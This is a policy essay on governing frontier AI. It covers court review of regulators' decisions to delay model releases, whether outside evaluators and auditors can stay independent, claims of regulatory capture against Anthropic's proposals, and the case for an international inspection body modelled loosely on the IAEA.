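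There is a good argument for involving a court. The Institute for Law & AI warns against the government using legally doubtful powers, not designed for frontier AI, without giving the company due process. In Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, for example, an administration able to block models on its own authority could have used that power to punish Anthropic.

A law could protect companies without requiring proof of imminent disaster. Third Way, a think tank, proposes mandatory vetting before release, with decisions that are "time-bound and reversible". For example, a regulator might delay a model for 60 days on reasonable suspicion, then have to persuade a judge to extend the delay. The company would lose two months if the regulator was wrong, but a dangerous model could be impossible to recall once released.

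### Whether outside judges would be independent

Amodei first proposed in September that evaluators work inside companies, citing the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by a company lacks that backing.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

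Amodei's November outline would partly address this by making evaluators a legal requirement. A law could also fund them through a levy on developers that a public agency collects and distributes. Evaluators would still be tempted to join the companies they evaluate, as bank supervisors are tempted to join banks, but a waiting period between the two jobs would reduce that temptation.

Private verifiers raise a similar problem if developers choose them, because a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Under ARI's blueprint, developers choose some of their verifiers, but the government also assigns audits. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends the FRONTIER Act's use of licensed private firms by arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet. That is a reason to pay many firms to invent tests, but it doesn't explain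 why the firm that invents a test should also decide whether its client has passed.

Public examiners have fewer conflicts of interest, but there may be too few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a scheme in which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through before it had finished evaluating them. Making models wait until the agency finishes would fix this but would give the agency less reason to hurry. The institute notes that there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for a government to examine directly.

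### Regulatory capture

Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Some critics who make this charge say Anthropic wants rules so demanding that its competitors will struggle to comply. Karpf argues nearly the opposite, that the rules would require little more than Anthropic already does and would leave the industry to regulate itself.

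The complaint about competitors is weak when applied to small firms, because Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. The framework could still favour Anthropic over other large companies that have spent less on safety.

The leaked bill gives Karpf's complaint more support, because it would have overridden some state laws as well as setting the demanding court test. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". But a rule can be good even if a company has an interest in it. Legislators can adopt the requirement for outside testing and reject the court test, provided they have enough expertise of their own to tell which parts mainly benefit the bill's author.

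### An international body

Every American proposal has an American institution judge risks that other countries share. An international body could represent those countries too, as 20 governments suggested in the September call published by the President of Finland. The Global Call's organisers want such a body to develop standard audits and verify compliance in any company or country. They think the existing network of national AI safety institutes could do some of this work.

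The IAEA is an imperfect model. Its inspectors can weigh uranium, but an AI inspector would have to judge whether safeguards are good enough, and people can disagree about that even when they see the same test results. The IAEA also can't punish a country by itself. If national regulators enforce the red lines, the government that hosts a leading developer would have to penalise its most valuable company based on foreign inspectors' findings.

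*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can continue safely, while people keep access to current, safe applications. Inspectors would not have to approve each new frontier model during the halt, but somebody would eventually have to decide when it was safe to resume. The countries furthest ahead would gain most from resuming early, while those furthest behind might prefer never to resume.
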